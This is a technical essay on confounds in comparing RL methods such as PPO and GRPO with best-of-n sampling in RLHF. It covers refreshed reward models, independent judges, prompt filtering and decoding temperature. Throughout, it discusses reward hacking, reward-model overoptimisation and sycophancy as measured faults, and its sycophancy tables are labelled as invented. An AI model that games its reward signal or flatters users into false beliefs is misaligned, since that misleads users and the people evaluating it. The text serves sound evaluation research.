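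Correcting the reward model errors that best-of-n exploits helps best-of-n, just as refreshing the reward model on RL samples helps RL. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model adversarially against rejection sampling and then used it for rejection sampling on film reviews. With 16 samples, the win rate against human-written responses was 38.2%, compared with 28.4% for the original reward model. With 128 samples, the gap was smaller, at 36.8% compared with 34.2%. If a researcher used this reward model for both RL and best-of-n, best-of-n would have an advantage from the start.

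### Iterated training at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes "iterated online RLHF", a pipeline that Anthropic refreshed roughly every week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest RLHF models and chose between pairs of answers. The team added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model, and then trained a new policy against it. They introduced this process because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data.

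About 44,000 of the final reward model's helpfulness comparisons came from the starting model, 52,000 from best-of-n (usually with $n = 16$), and 22,000 from RLHF models over about five weeks. Best-of-n therefore supplied 44% of these comparisons and RL 19%, so the data could correct the reward model for exploits found by best-of-n as well as by RL.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the newer data helped. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on an equal-sized mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They ran RL against each with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so the gain didn't come from a larger dataset.

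This is good evidence that a reward model's training history affects the result of RL. It doesn't show what RL contributed, because both runs used RL, and best-of-n might have gained just as much from the newer data. The mixture combined best-of-n and RL samples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The two runs also drew some of their training prompts from different datasets, and the experiment measured helpfulness, not a fault such as flattery.

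In an appendix, Bai and colleagues judged that their online RLHF models performed about as well as best-of-64 or better, but they called the comparison very rough. Best-of-64 used an earlier reward model, trained on different data with different settings, so a better reward model could explain the RL models' result just as well as a better optimiser could.

### Rejection sampling before PPO in Llama 2

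Meta's pipeline for *Llama 2* (2023) is even harder to interpret because the optimiser changed partway through. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of answers it hasn't seen, so before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from the latest chat models. Annotators usually compared answers from two different model variants, sampled at different temperatures.

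Meta trained five successive versions. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with the best reward model available at each stage. After that, it ran PPO starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint.

The step from the fourth version to the fifth therefore doesn't isolate the effect of PPO. The fifth version could also have benefited from newer comparisons, a better reward model and another round of rejection sampling. PPO started from a model that had already been through several rounds of selection, not from the original supervised model. The earlier comparisons may have made the reward model more reliable on answers from rejection sampling than on those PPO would find. That would have put PPO at a disadvantage, while later comparisons of PPO models' answers would have helped it.

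The sequence does rule out PPO as the cause of faults that appeared before the fifth version. For example, the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from the second version, and the problem eased when later rounds also used the best answers from earlier versions. But all of these versions were fine-tuned on selected answers, so they can't show how best-of-n would have performed with frozen weights.

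### Reward models that change during training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how refreshing the reward model affects overoptimisation. They ran four rounds of PPO on a small model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

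Every arm in that study used PPO, so it can't show whether best-of-n would have gained as much. It does show that the "RL arm" can vary between rounds. The same PPO algorithm may overoptimise to different degrees in the first and fourth rounds because the reward model has changed.

Some newer methods update the reward model during a single RL run. *Cooper* (2025) did this for math problems and compared it with RL against a fixed reward model. With the fixed model, accuracy on 500 problems fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. With the updated model, accuracy kept improving and ended at 58.05%. Comparing best-of-n with only one of these RL runs could make RL look much more or much less prone to reward hacking, depending on which run was used.

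In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns from groups of the policy's own answers at every training step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead keeps a changing list of penalties. A separate language model searches the training answers, especially those the update is about to reinforce, for signs of reward hacking and describes each pattern it finds. A judge checks later answers for these patterns so that the reward can penalise them.

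If the reward model is updated during RL training, using its final version for best-of-n doesn't make the comparison fair. The updates penalize behavior found in the RL policy's outputs, while exploits specific to best-of-n could remain because its outputs weren't used to update the reward model. Using the initial reward model for best-of-n would also be unfair, because it lacks the corrections made during RL training.

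### Designs that remove the confound

The simplest solution is to train the reward model on samples from the reference policy and freeze it before either arm starts, so that neither arm's samples influence its scoring. But the reward model is then weakest on answers far from the reference policy. If RL looks worse, this setup doesn't show whether it would still look worse had the reward model also been trained on comparisons of such answers.

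A crossed design can answer that by varying the source of the comparisons and the optimiser separately. Researchers first train a reward model on reference samples and use it for a pilot PPO run and a pilot best-of-n run. They then build three datasets of equal size. One contains only reference answers, another replaces half of these with answers from the PPO pilot, and the third replaces half with answers from the best-of-n pilot. The same raters should label all three over the same period, on the same prompts. Bai and colleagues noted that their crowdworkers' judgements probably improved over time, which could make newer data look better. Researchers then train a new reward model on each dataset, freeze it, and use it for both best-of-n and PPO, starting each from the original reference policy.

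These invented sycophancy rates show how to read the results.

| Source of the added comparisons | Best-of-64 | PPO | PPO minus best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Best-of-64 pilot | 24% | 39% | +15 points |
| PPO pilot | 29% | 31% | +2 points |

With only the reward model from the PPO pilot, a researcher would conclude that RL added 2 points of sycophancy, but with only the one from the best-of-64 pilot, they would conclude that it added 15. The 13-point difference is the interaction between the optimiser and the source of the data. Here each method is least sycophantic with a reward model trained on its own kind of answers. If the gap had been about 12 points in every row, the source of the comparisons could not have explained it. When the rows differ this much, researchers should report all of them, because an average would depend on which rows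 they included.

*RS-DPO* (2024) ran a partial version of this experiment. It compared two reward models with the same architecture, one trained on a larger collection of preference data and the other on only the WebGPT part of it. Switching to the second lowered PPO's performance notably, and the paper concludes that PPO is more sensitive to the reward model's quality. This is an interaction between optimiser and reward model, but the reward models differed in the amount and variety of their training data, not in which policy wrote the answers.

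A change in the data can also alter the size of the scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied comparisons in which the preferred answer is the true best of $N$ draws. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same policy. With unlimited data and no ties, the learned reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{(N)}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x) \approx (N-1)\log Q + \text{constant},$$

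where $Q$ is the answer's rank, as before. The order of the answers is correct for every $N$, but the gaps between their scores grow with $N$. Between a median answer and one at the 90th percentile, the gap is 0.6 points for $N = 2$ and 8.8 points for $N = 16$.

Wider gaps between reward scores don't affect best-of-n, but they make PPO optimise harder at the same penalty coefficient. In a crossed design, researchers therefore need to match the amount of optimisation separately for each reward model, or they might mistake the effect of wider gaps for the effect of better data. Pukdee and colleagues also show that a large $N$ leaves few comparisons between answers of middling quality, so with limited data the reward models may differ in accuracy as well as in scale.

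Researchers can also update the reward model equally for both methods. After each round, they collect the same number of answers from PPO and best-of-n, have people compare them, and add all the comparisons to one dataset. They then train a single new reward model on that dataset, restart PPO from the reference policy, and run best-of-n again. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that about three rounds might provide most of the gain, though they tested only PPO.

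Alternatively, each arm can have its own reward model, updated on its own samples with the same number of labels. This helps a developer choose between two complete pipelines, but it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect, because the reward models may also differ.

### Why the judge must be independent

If the shared reward model also judged the answers, the method that exploited its mistakes most would look best. Researchers can avoid this by judging the answers with a second reward model trained on different comparisons. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran RL against one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign of overoptimisation.

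The test can miss mistakes that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. If the raters liked flattery, both halves of the data would reflect that and both models would score flattery highly. Fresh ratings from the same people would have the same problem. A better test for sycophancy is to use questions with known answers and check whether the chatbot accepts a user's false claim. The larger reward model that Gao and colleagues used as a gold standard suits studies of overoptimisation, but it can't show whether an answer is true.

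A judge can also be accurate for one arm and inaccurate for the other. The WebGPT team trained a "validation" reward model on held-out data, and found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n but wasn't a good guide when they used RL against a reward model. Suppose 40% of each arm's responses contain flattery, and the judge misses 10% of those from best-of-n but 30% of those from PPO. The measured rates would be 36% for best-of-n and 28% for PPO, so PPO would look 8 percentage points better even though the arms are equal. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions from each arm separately.

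Meta's results show that the choice of judge can change the size of an effect. Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third RLHF version onward when Meta scored them with its own reward models. Those scores might have been biased towards Llama 2-Chat, which was trained against the same reward models, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The latest version still won more than 60% of the time, but by a smaller margin.

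The judge should also stay fixed while the arms change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with a less visible form of reward hacking. A judge updated along with them might also fail to detect it.

### Is a frozen reward model too artificial?

Developers might object that they don't keep their reward models frozen in practice. Anthropic and Meta both updated theirs because old reward models become unreliable, so an experiment with a frozen one could show faults in RL that updates would have corrected in a real pipeline.

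The objection is right that the fault rate of PPO against a frozen reward model is a poor estimate of the rate for a chatbot trained over many rounds with a refreshed reward model. But when a refreshed pipeline produces less flattery, the improvement may come from the new comparisons, and we can't tell from the pipeline alone how much RL added or removed.

A frozen reward model is also less unusual than the objection suggests. In Anthropic's pipeline, each new policy was trained against a reward model that was already finished. Researchers could take the reward model from any round, apply best-of-n to the policy that round's RL started from, and compare the results with those of RL. The reward model's history would still matter, which is why the crossed design varies it. Some open projects can't afford fresh human feedback. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe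 for repeated rounds of training in which a preference model, built beforehand from public datasets, replaces the human raters.

Freezing the reward model doesn't work for methods such as Cooper, which update it throughout the RL run, because that would remove part of the method that researchers want to test. They can still compare such a method with best-of-n by giving both arms the same number of reward model updates, each based on that arm's own answers, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of the optimiser and the updates.

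## Giving both arms the same prompts

Even when both arms share a frozen reward model, they use it on different questions. PPO uses it only on the training prompts and carries what it learns over to new ones, whereas best-of-n uses it on every test prompt. A gap between the arms on test prompts may therefore come from the way the trained policy generalises, even if both methods respond to the scores in the same way. (Distilled best-of-n also learns from training prompts, so it has the same need to generalise.)

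### A training mix with no false premises

Suppose all the training prompts ask for advice, such as whether to take a job or send a message to an ex. The reward model scores answers that agree with the user highest, and PPO trains the policy to agree. The test uses questions built on a false premise, such as which antibiotic works best against flu, when none does because flu is viral. The reference policy accepts the premise 20% of the time.

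Two hypothetical reward models score advice identically but differ on false premises. One ranks every correction above every agreeing answer, and the other does the reverse. The best-of-4 rates below are calculated from the 20%, and the PPO rates are invented.

| Arm | Accepts the premise, if the reward model favours correction | Accepts the premise, if the reward model favours agreement |
|---|---|---|
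| Best-of-4 | 0.2% | 59% |
| PPO, trained on advice only | 35% | 35% |
| PPO, trained on advice and false premises | 2% | 57% |

PPO trained on advice prompts gives the same result in both columns because the reward model never scored an answer to a false-premise question during training. RL looks 35 points worse than best-of-n in one column and 24 points better in the other, but neither gap shows how PPO responds when the reward model scores such answers. Once the training mix includes false-premise questions, the two arms are within 2 points of each other.

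Researchers can check for this without retraining by scoring the PPO answers to the test prompts with the reward model. If the agreeing answers score below the reference policy's corrections, the reward model did not reward agreement on those prompts, and the behaviour must have another cause.

We don't know how far agreeableness would spread, but training on narrow prompts can have wide effects. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers fine-tuned an image generator on prompts as narrow as 45 animals and 3 activities. The effects carried over to other animals, everyday objects and, in one case, new activities such as taking an exam. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites work in which RL on one area of mathematics, such as geometry, improved results in another, such as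 algebra. These examples mostly involve useful skills, and a fault like agreeableness might not spread as easily.

### Three sets of test prompts

To separate generalisation from the response to the reward, researchers can test both arms on the training prompts, held-out prompts from the same source, and prompts chosen to include a kind of question that the training prompts lack.

On the training prompts, both arms had the reward model's scores for the test questions, so a gap suggests that the methods respond differently to the same scores. If the gap is wider on held-out prompts from the same source, the policy has probably learned something tied to individual prompts, such as corrections to the particular myths it saw in training. A gap that appears only on the shifted set suggests a difference in generalisation. If PPO were 3 points more sycophantic than best-of-n on training prompts,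 4 points on held-out ones and 15 on shifted ones, roughly 12 of the 15 points would come from how training generalised. This estimate is rough because the reference policy may itself be more sycophantic on some sets than on others, so the results should include its rate on each set.

Theory offers some reassurance about held-out prompts but little about prompts from a different distribution. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the generalisation error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the bound. Their proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends a guarantee for its own algorithm to new prompts if the training prompts cover them well, a condition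 that a training mix without false-premise prompts would fail.

Best-of-n depends on generalisation too, because the reward model was trained on a limited set of prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a family of reasoning models, found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or even caused training to collapse. It therefore used only a subset of the reward model's own prompts for RLHF and left out mathematics and competitive programming. A mathematics test of this setup would compare a policy that saw no mathematics during RLHF with best-of-n guided by a reward model that its developers don't trust on that subject. The shifted set should be new to the policy but familiar to the reward model, or researchers won't know which of the two failed to generalise.

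### Reddit posts, news articles and longer instructions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared a supervised model, best-of-16 and PPO on prompts that resembled the training data and prompts that differed from it. All the main models were based on LLaMA 7B, and each arm's score was how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to a reference answer.

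For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and tested on held-out posts and news articles. Best-of-16 beat PPO, and PPO beat the supervised model, on both test sets. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news, and human raters also agree with one another less about news summaries, so the reward model may have generalised almost perfectly. Kirk and colleagues attribute the drop in best-of-16 to the supervised model that wrote its candidates.

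For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm models, and PPO beat best-of-16 on every set. All three arms generalised about equally well to AlpacaEval, a mixture of instructions from other datasets. PPO generalised much better to instructions with several linked steps. They didn't investigate why the ranking of PPO and best-of-16 reversed between the two tasks.

The choice of judge may have affected these comparisons. To validate GPT-4, Kirk and colleagues had people label 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's summary to the reference.

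| Judge | Reddit: PPO | Reddit: supervised | News: PPO | News: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

When the prompts shifted, PPO's lead over the supervised model grew from 0 to 16 points according to GPT-4, but shrank from 8 points to 0 according to people. With only 25 inputs per set, each rate has a standard error of up to about 10 points, so chance could explain the disagreement, but it is still a reason to validate the judge on each prompt set as well as on each arm.

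The clearest difference between PPO and best-of-n was in diversity. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries of a single post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both wording and meaning, though this comparison had no best-of-n arm. PPO's summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike than the supervised model's, while best-of-16's were at least about as varied. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why PPO's style became more uniform across prompts. But the study had no distilled arm, so the cause need not be RL. Strengthening the KL penalty further reduced the diversity of answers to a single prompt.

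A follow-up, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. It distinguished diversity in next-token predictions from diversity in complete outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently.

### How a filter changes the prompts

Two arms trained on the same list of prompts can still learn from different ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drops any prompt for which no answer passes. GRPO scores the answers to a prompt relative to one another, so a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update (apart from any KL penalty).

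The table shows what happens to three prompts when a program marks eight answers to each as right or wrong.

| Chance that an answer is correct | Average number of correct answers out of 8 | Chance of at least one correct answer | Chance that GRPO learns from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 4 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 98% | 7.84 | about 100% | 15% |

If the rejection-sampling arm keeps every correct answer, it trains on the easiest prompt 49 times as much as on the hardest. If it keeps one correct answer per prompt, the ratio falls to about 7. GRPO learns mostly from the prompt of medium difficulty.

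*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same bias towards easy prompts when every prompt gets an equal number of samples. Filtering can remove many prompts. For a recommendation task, *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) drew eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts and kept at most one response per prompt that passed its checks, which left only 1,940 prompts (32%).

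With a reward model, eight answers rarely get exactly the same score, so GRPO's built-in filter seldom applies. Developers may still keep only prompts whose best answer scores above a threshold. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 prompts contain a false premise, and that answers correcting the premise tend to score low. If the threshold keeps 10% of these prompts and 60% of the others, the share of false-premise prompts falls from 10% to 1.8%. Developers may not have intended this change, and they could still truthfully report that both arms began with the same 10,000 prompts.

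### How much of RL's advantage comes from the prompts

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning with several RL algorithms on about 860,000 math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its version of rejection sampling, RAFT, runs in repeated rounds and samples four new responses per prompt in each. A variant called RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO, which correct for slightly outdated samples and limit the size of updates.

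| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| REINFORCE with prompt filter | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts with only wrong answers, but this refers to its advantage over REINFORCE. When REINFORCE drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, it closes the whole gap with GRPO, which is 2.4 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. In a further experiment on Llama, dropping the all-wrong prompts mattered most, though the experiment measured accuracy on the training problems.

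Discarding all-wrong prompts can't explain GRPO's lead over rejection sampling (RAFT), because RAFT doesn't train on wrong answers. GRPO leads RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama, and the two techniques in RAFT++ recover 3.8 and 1.7 of those points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the small remainder comes from exploration. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its answers soon became less varied and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, while GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, kept improving. They didn't test RAFT without the all-correct prompts, which GRPO ignores, so some of the remainder might come from the choice of prompts.

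Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute more of RL's advantage to the filter in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* They trained models that process images and text, and sorted the training examples by whether the starting model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. Supervised training on only the middle group gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 60.4% on tests that differed from the training data, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for supervised training on all the examples. Dropping only the hardest examples gave 62.1%. However, in most of these experiments the supervised arm learned from correct labels rather than its own selected answers.

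Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the idea with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that the right prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but they did not. On a synthetic counting task, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy and rejection sampling 66.9% when both used only prompts that the starting model sometimes solved. Rejection sampling did slightly better with the unfiltered mixture, at 69.6%. GRPO also led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and by 9.2 on the mixture, where both arms drew 19,200 answers.

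Even so, the two arms did not learn equally from each prompt. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 prompts in the mixture but supplied only 595 (7.5%) of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixture came from hard problems, where it raised accuracy from the starting model's 29.0% to 58.0%. Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

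*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of answers per prompt mattered. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised training on one correct answer per prompt generalised worse than RL, which used eight answers per prompt. Supervised training on as many correct answers as RL used, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number RL used, closed it. But the supervised data came from an RL-trained model or a larger model, so the experiment doesn't show that rejection sampling from the reference policy would do as well.

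### Keeping the prompts equal

Researchers should put all prompts into one logged pool, label each by type, and set aside the held-out and shifted sets before any training. Kirk and colleagues built shifted sets for a second group of models by splitting the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum. Held-out prompts should differ from the training prompts in more than wording. Chaudhry, for example, kept problems with the same structure from appearing in both sets. Reusing the supervised fine-tuning prompts is the simplest choice, but Lambert warns that it can cause some overfitting and notes that prompt selection is poorly documented in the literature.

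Any filter should be run once, on the reference policy's answers, and every trained arm should get the same surviving prompts. The log should show how many prompts of each type entered the filter and how many passed. A filter inside the algorithm needs its own record, because the prompts it removes change as the policy improves. In Chaudhry's GRPO runs on mixed prompts, the share of groups that contributed nothing to the update rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25.

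Equal exposure means that each prompt supplies the same number of training answers in every trained arm. Capping the answers kept per prompt prevents easy prompts from dominating the training data, and extra sampling can supply the missing answers for hard ones. Researchers can remove any prompts that never yield an acceptable answer from all arms, or report them separately. Best-of-n involves no training, so it has no exposure to match, but running it on both the training and test prompts provides the baseline for separating generalisation from the response to the reward.

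Researchers should report results separately for each prompt set and question type. If PPO looks worse only on a type missing from its training prompts, they can add prompts of that type and retrain from the reference policy. In the antibiotics example, this would shrink the gap from 35 points to 2.

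## Decoding settings as a confound

Even when both arms answer the same prompts, the measured fault rate depends on the decoding settings, which control how text is sampled from a policy's probabilities. The main ones are the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, and the nucleus cut-off, which excludes unlikely tokens. The same value can affect PPO and best-of-n very differently, so using identical settings for both arms does not guarantee a fair comparison.

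### Temperature and nucleus sampling

At each step the policy gives every possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$. At temperature $T$, the software samples from

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and higher ones even out the probabilities. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

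Suppose a chatbot's reply to a false claim depends on a single token, which either agrees with the claim or corrects it. Training raises the probability of agreeing from 0.48 to 0.52.

| Decoding | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

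Training changed the policy by the same amount in every row. Greedy decoding can also hide a change, since a rise in probability from 10% to 40% would score 0% both times. Over many questions these errors partly cancel. If the starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and training raised each by 4 points, about 4% of the questions would cross the halfway mark, so a greedy test would get the average change roughly right. The error is largest when many questions are close to a tie.

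Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. If the next token either agrees with the user or begins a correction, and $p$ is 0.9, a policy that gives agreement a probability of 88% keeps both options, while one that gives it 92% loses the correction and always agrees. Training that raises the probability of agreement by 4 points therefore raises the measured rate by 12 points, from 88% to 100%.

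### Why one setting treats the arms differently

Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a policy's probability on fewer tokens. On a test of gender bias, Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models scored much like a model without RL sampled at a temperature of about 0.6. They suggested, as a rough explanation, that RLHF lowers a model's "effective temperature". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF policy's probabilities on multiple-choice questions poorly matched how often it was right. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the mismatch on three tests.

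Newer work on RL with checkable answers finds the same sharpening. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 16 answers to each of 120 competition mathematics problems at temperature 0.6. The base model's answers to a problem began in 15.6 different ways on average, and the RL model's in 3.2. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) drew answers in groups of three. At least two answers earned different rewards in 45.4% of groups before GRPO training and in 10.8% after.

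Researchers measure sharpness by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability. In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), entropy fell steeply early in training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and stayed low. But *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that fixing numerical errors in one DAPO setup turned a collapse in entropy into a rapid rise. It suggests that some earlier reports of collapse were artefacts of numerical precision. Because entropy can fall or rise during RL, researchers have to measure the sharpness of an RL arm.

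Sharpening alone can look like a change in sycophancy. If RL only sharpened the policy, as much as a temperature of 0.6 would, agreement would rise from 60% to 66% on one question and fall from 40% to 34% on another. Whether RL appeared to increase or reduce sycophancy would then depend on which kind of question the test used.

Best-of-n has a different problem, because it needs varied candidates. Under greedy decoding all n candidates are identical, so selecting among them with the reward model has no effect. Low temperatures also reduce variety, but less severely. In the antibiotics example, at temperature 1, the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and best-of-4 agrees 59% of the time if the reward model scores agreement higher. At temperature 0.5, those rates would fall to 6% and 22% with the same reward model and n.

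The best temperature for drawing candidates also changes with the model and with the number of candidates, n. For the RLHF version of *Llama 2*, Meta got the highest maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, and concluded that the temperature needs to be readjusted during training. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and calculated how often at least one of n answers would be correct. For every fixed temperature, an ideal mixture of temperatures did about 10% better at some values of n. Choosing a single temperature for each n recovered much of the difference.

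Lowering the temperature also changes the distribution from which KL divergence is measured. At temperature 0.5, best-of-4 in the example raises agreement from 6% to 22%, a divergence of 0.14 nats from the cooled reference policy. The divergence from the reference policy at temperature 1, which agrees 20% of the time, is less than 0.001 nats, because selection has roughly undone the cooling. Measuring from the cooled policy therefore overstates the divergence from the temperature-1 reference in this example, but it can understate it over a long answer. Cooling this one choice adds 0.08 nats, so an answer with 50 such choices would be 4 nats from the temperature-1 reference before any selection, which is more than the divergence produced by best-of-64.

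### How far evaluation settings move results

The broadest measurements come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, changing one setting at a time.

| What changed | Largest reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15% |
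| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8% |
| Computing cluster | up to 8% |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The paper averages over several random seeds before comparing temperatures and top-p values. The largest effects across many small tests probably still include some noise, because one of the test sets has only 30 problems and one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper describes differences between evaluation software as generally 1 to 2 points, but one of the two models it compared scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another.

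Effects of this size can exceed the gain that a paper credits to RL. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10–15% from applying RL to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model when they used a standardised evaluation. The same evaluation did show significant gains from RL on Qwen2.5 base models, so it was able to detect such gains.

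Temperature can also reverse a ranking. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) studied text generators that learn by trying to fool a second network, mostly through reinforcement learning. On a synthetic test where lower scores are better, four such generators had published scores between 6.91 and 8.74, against 9.40 for ordinary supervised training. Lowering the supervised model's temperature from 1 to 0.4 brought its score to 5.50, better than all four. The test ignored diversity, so they proposed a temperature sweep, which samples each model at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity. The supervised models did better throughout the sweep.

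Methods closer to RLHF are also sensitive to decoding settings. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compared several ways of training on preferences and found that the advantage of RSO, which learns from responses chosen by rejection sampling, was less obvious at lower temperatures. Variational best-of-n's lead over standard PPO on summarisation also depended on temperature.

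### Is the RL policy just a colder reference policy?

If the arms differed only in entropy, adjusting the temperature would make them alike. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by raising the temperature of an RL-trained model until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. When allowed many attempts, the RL model then solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model, so lower entropy explained only part of the difference.

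Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite, sharpening the base model by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On the MATH-500 problems, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On harder competition problems, sharpening did not consistently improve accuracy.

The range of temperatures also matters. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that drawing more samples at a single temperature did not raise a base model to the level of its RL-trained version, but pooling samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4 did. A problem counted as solved if any sample solved it, so the result is weak evidence about the typical answer a user sees.

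Overconfidence is closer to the faults people complain about in chatbots. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the temperature to its maximum and found that language models still preferred confident phrases to hedged ones. An open reward model in the same study scored confident phrases 0.8 on average and hedged phrases −1.9. Best-of-n with that reward model would probably favour confident phrases too, so a fault that persists when the temperature changes need not come from the RL algorithm.

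### Length limits, system prompts and templates

Software usually stops an answer after a fixed number of tokens, which cuts off more answers from the method that produces longer ones. Suppose half of the best-of-n answers have 200 tokens and half have 400, while half of the PPO answers have 300 and half have 900. PPO's answers are 300 tokens longer on average, but a limit of 400 tokens would reduce the gap to 50.

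A token limit can also distort measurements of other faults. An answer that opens with praise and corrects the user in its last paragraph looks purely flattering if the limit cuts off the correction. In best-of-n, the reward model may also have to score unfinished candidates. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and the RL model's answers averaged 6,504, about twice the base model's 3,248. A limit of 4,096 would have hurt the RL model far more than the base model. The evaluations Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

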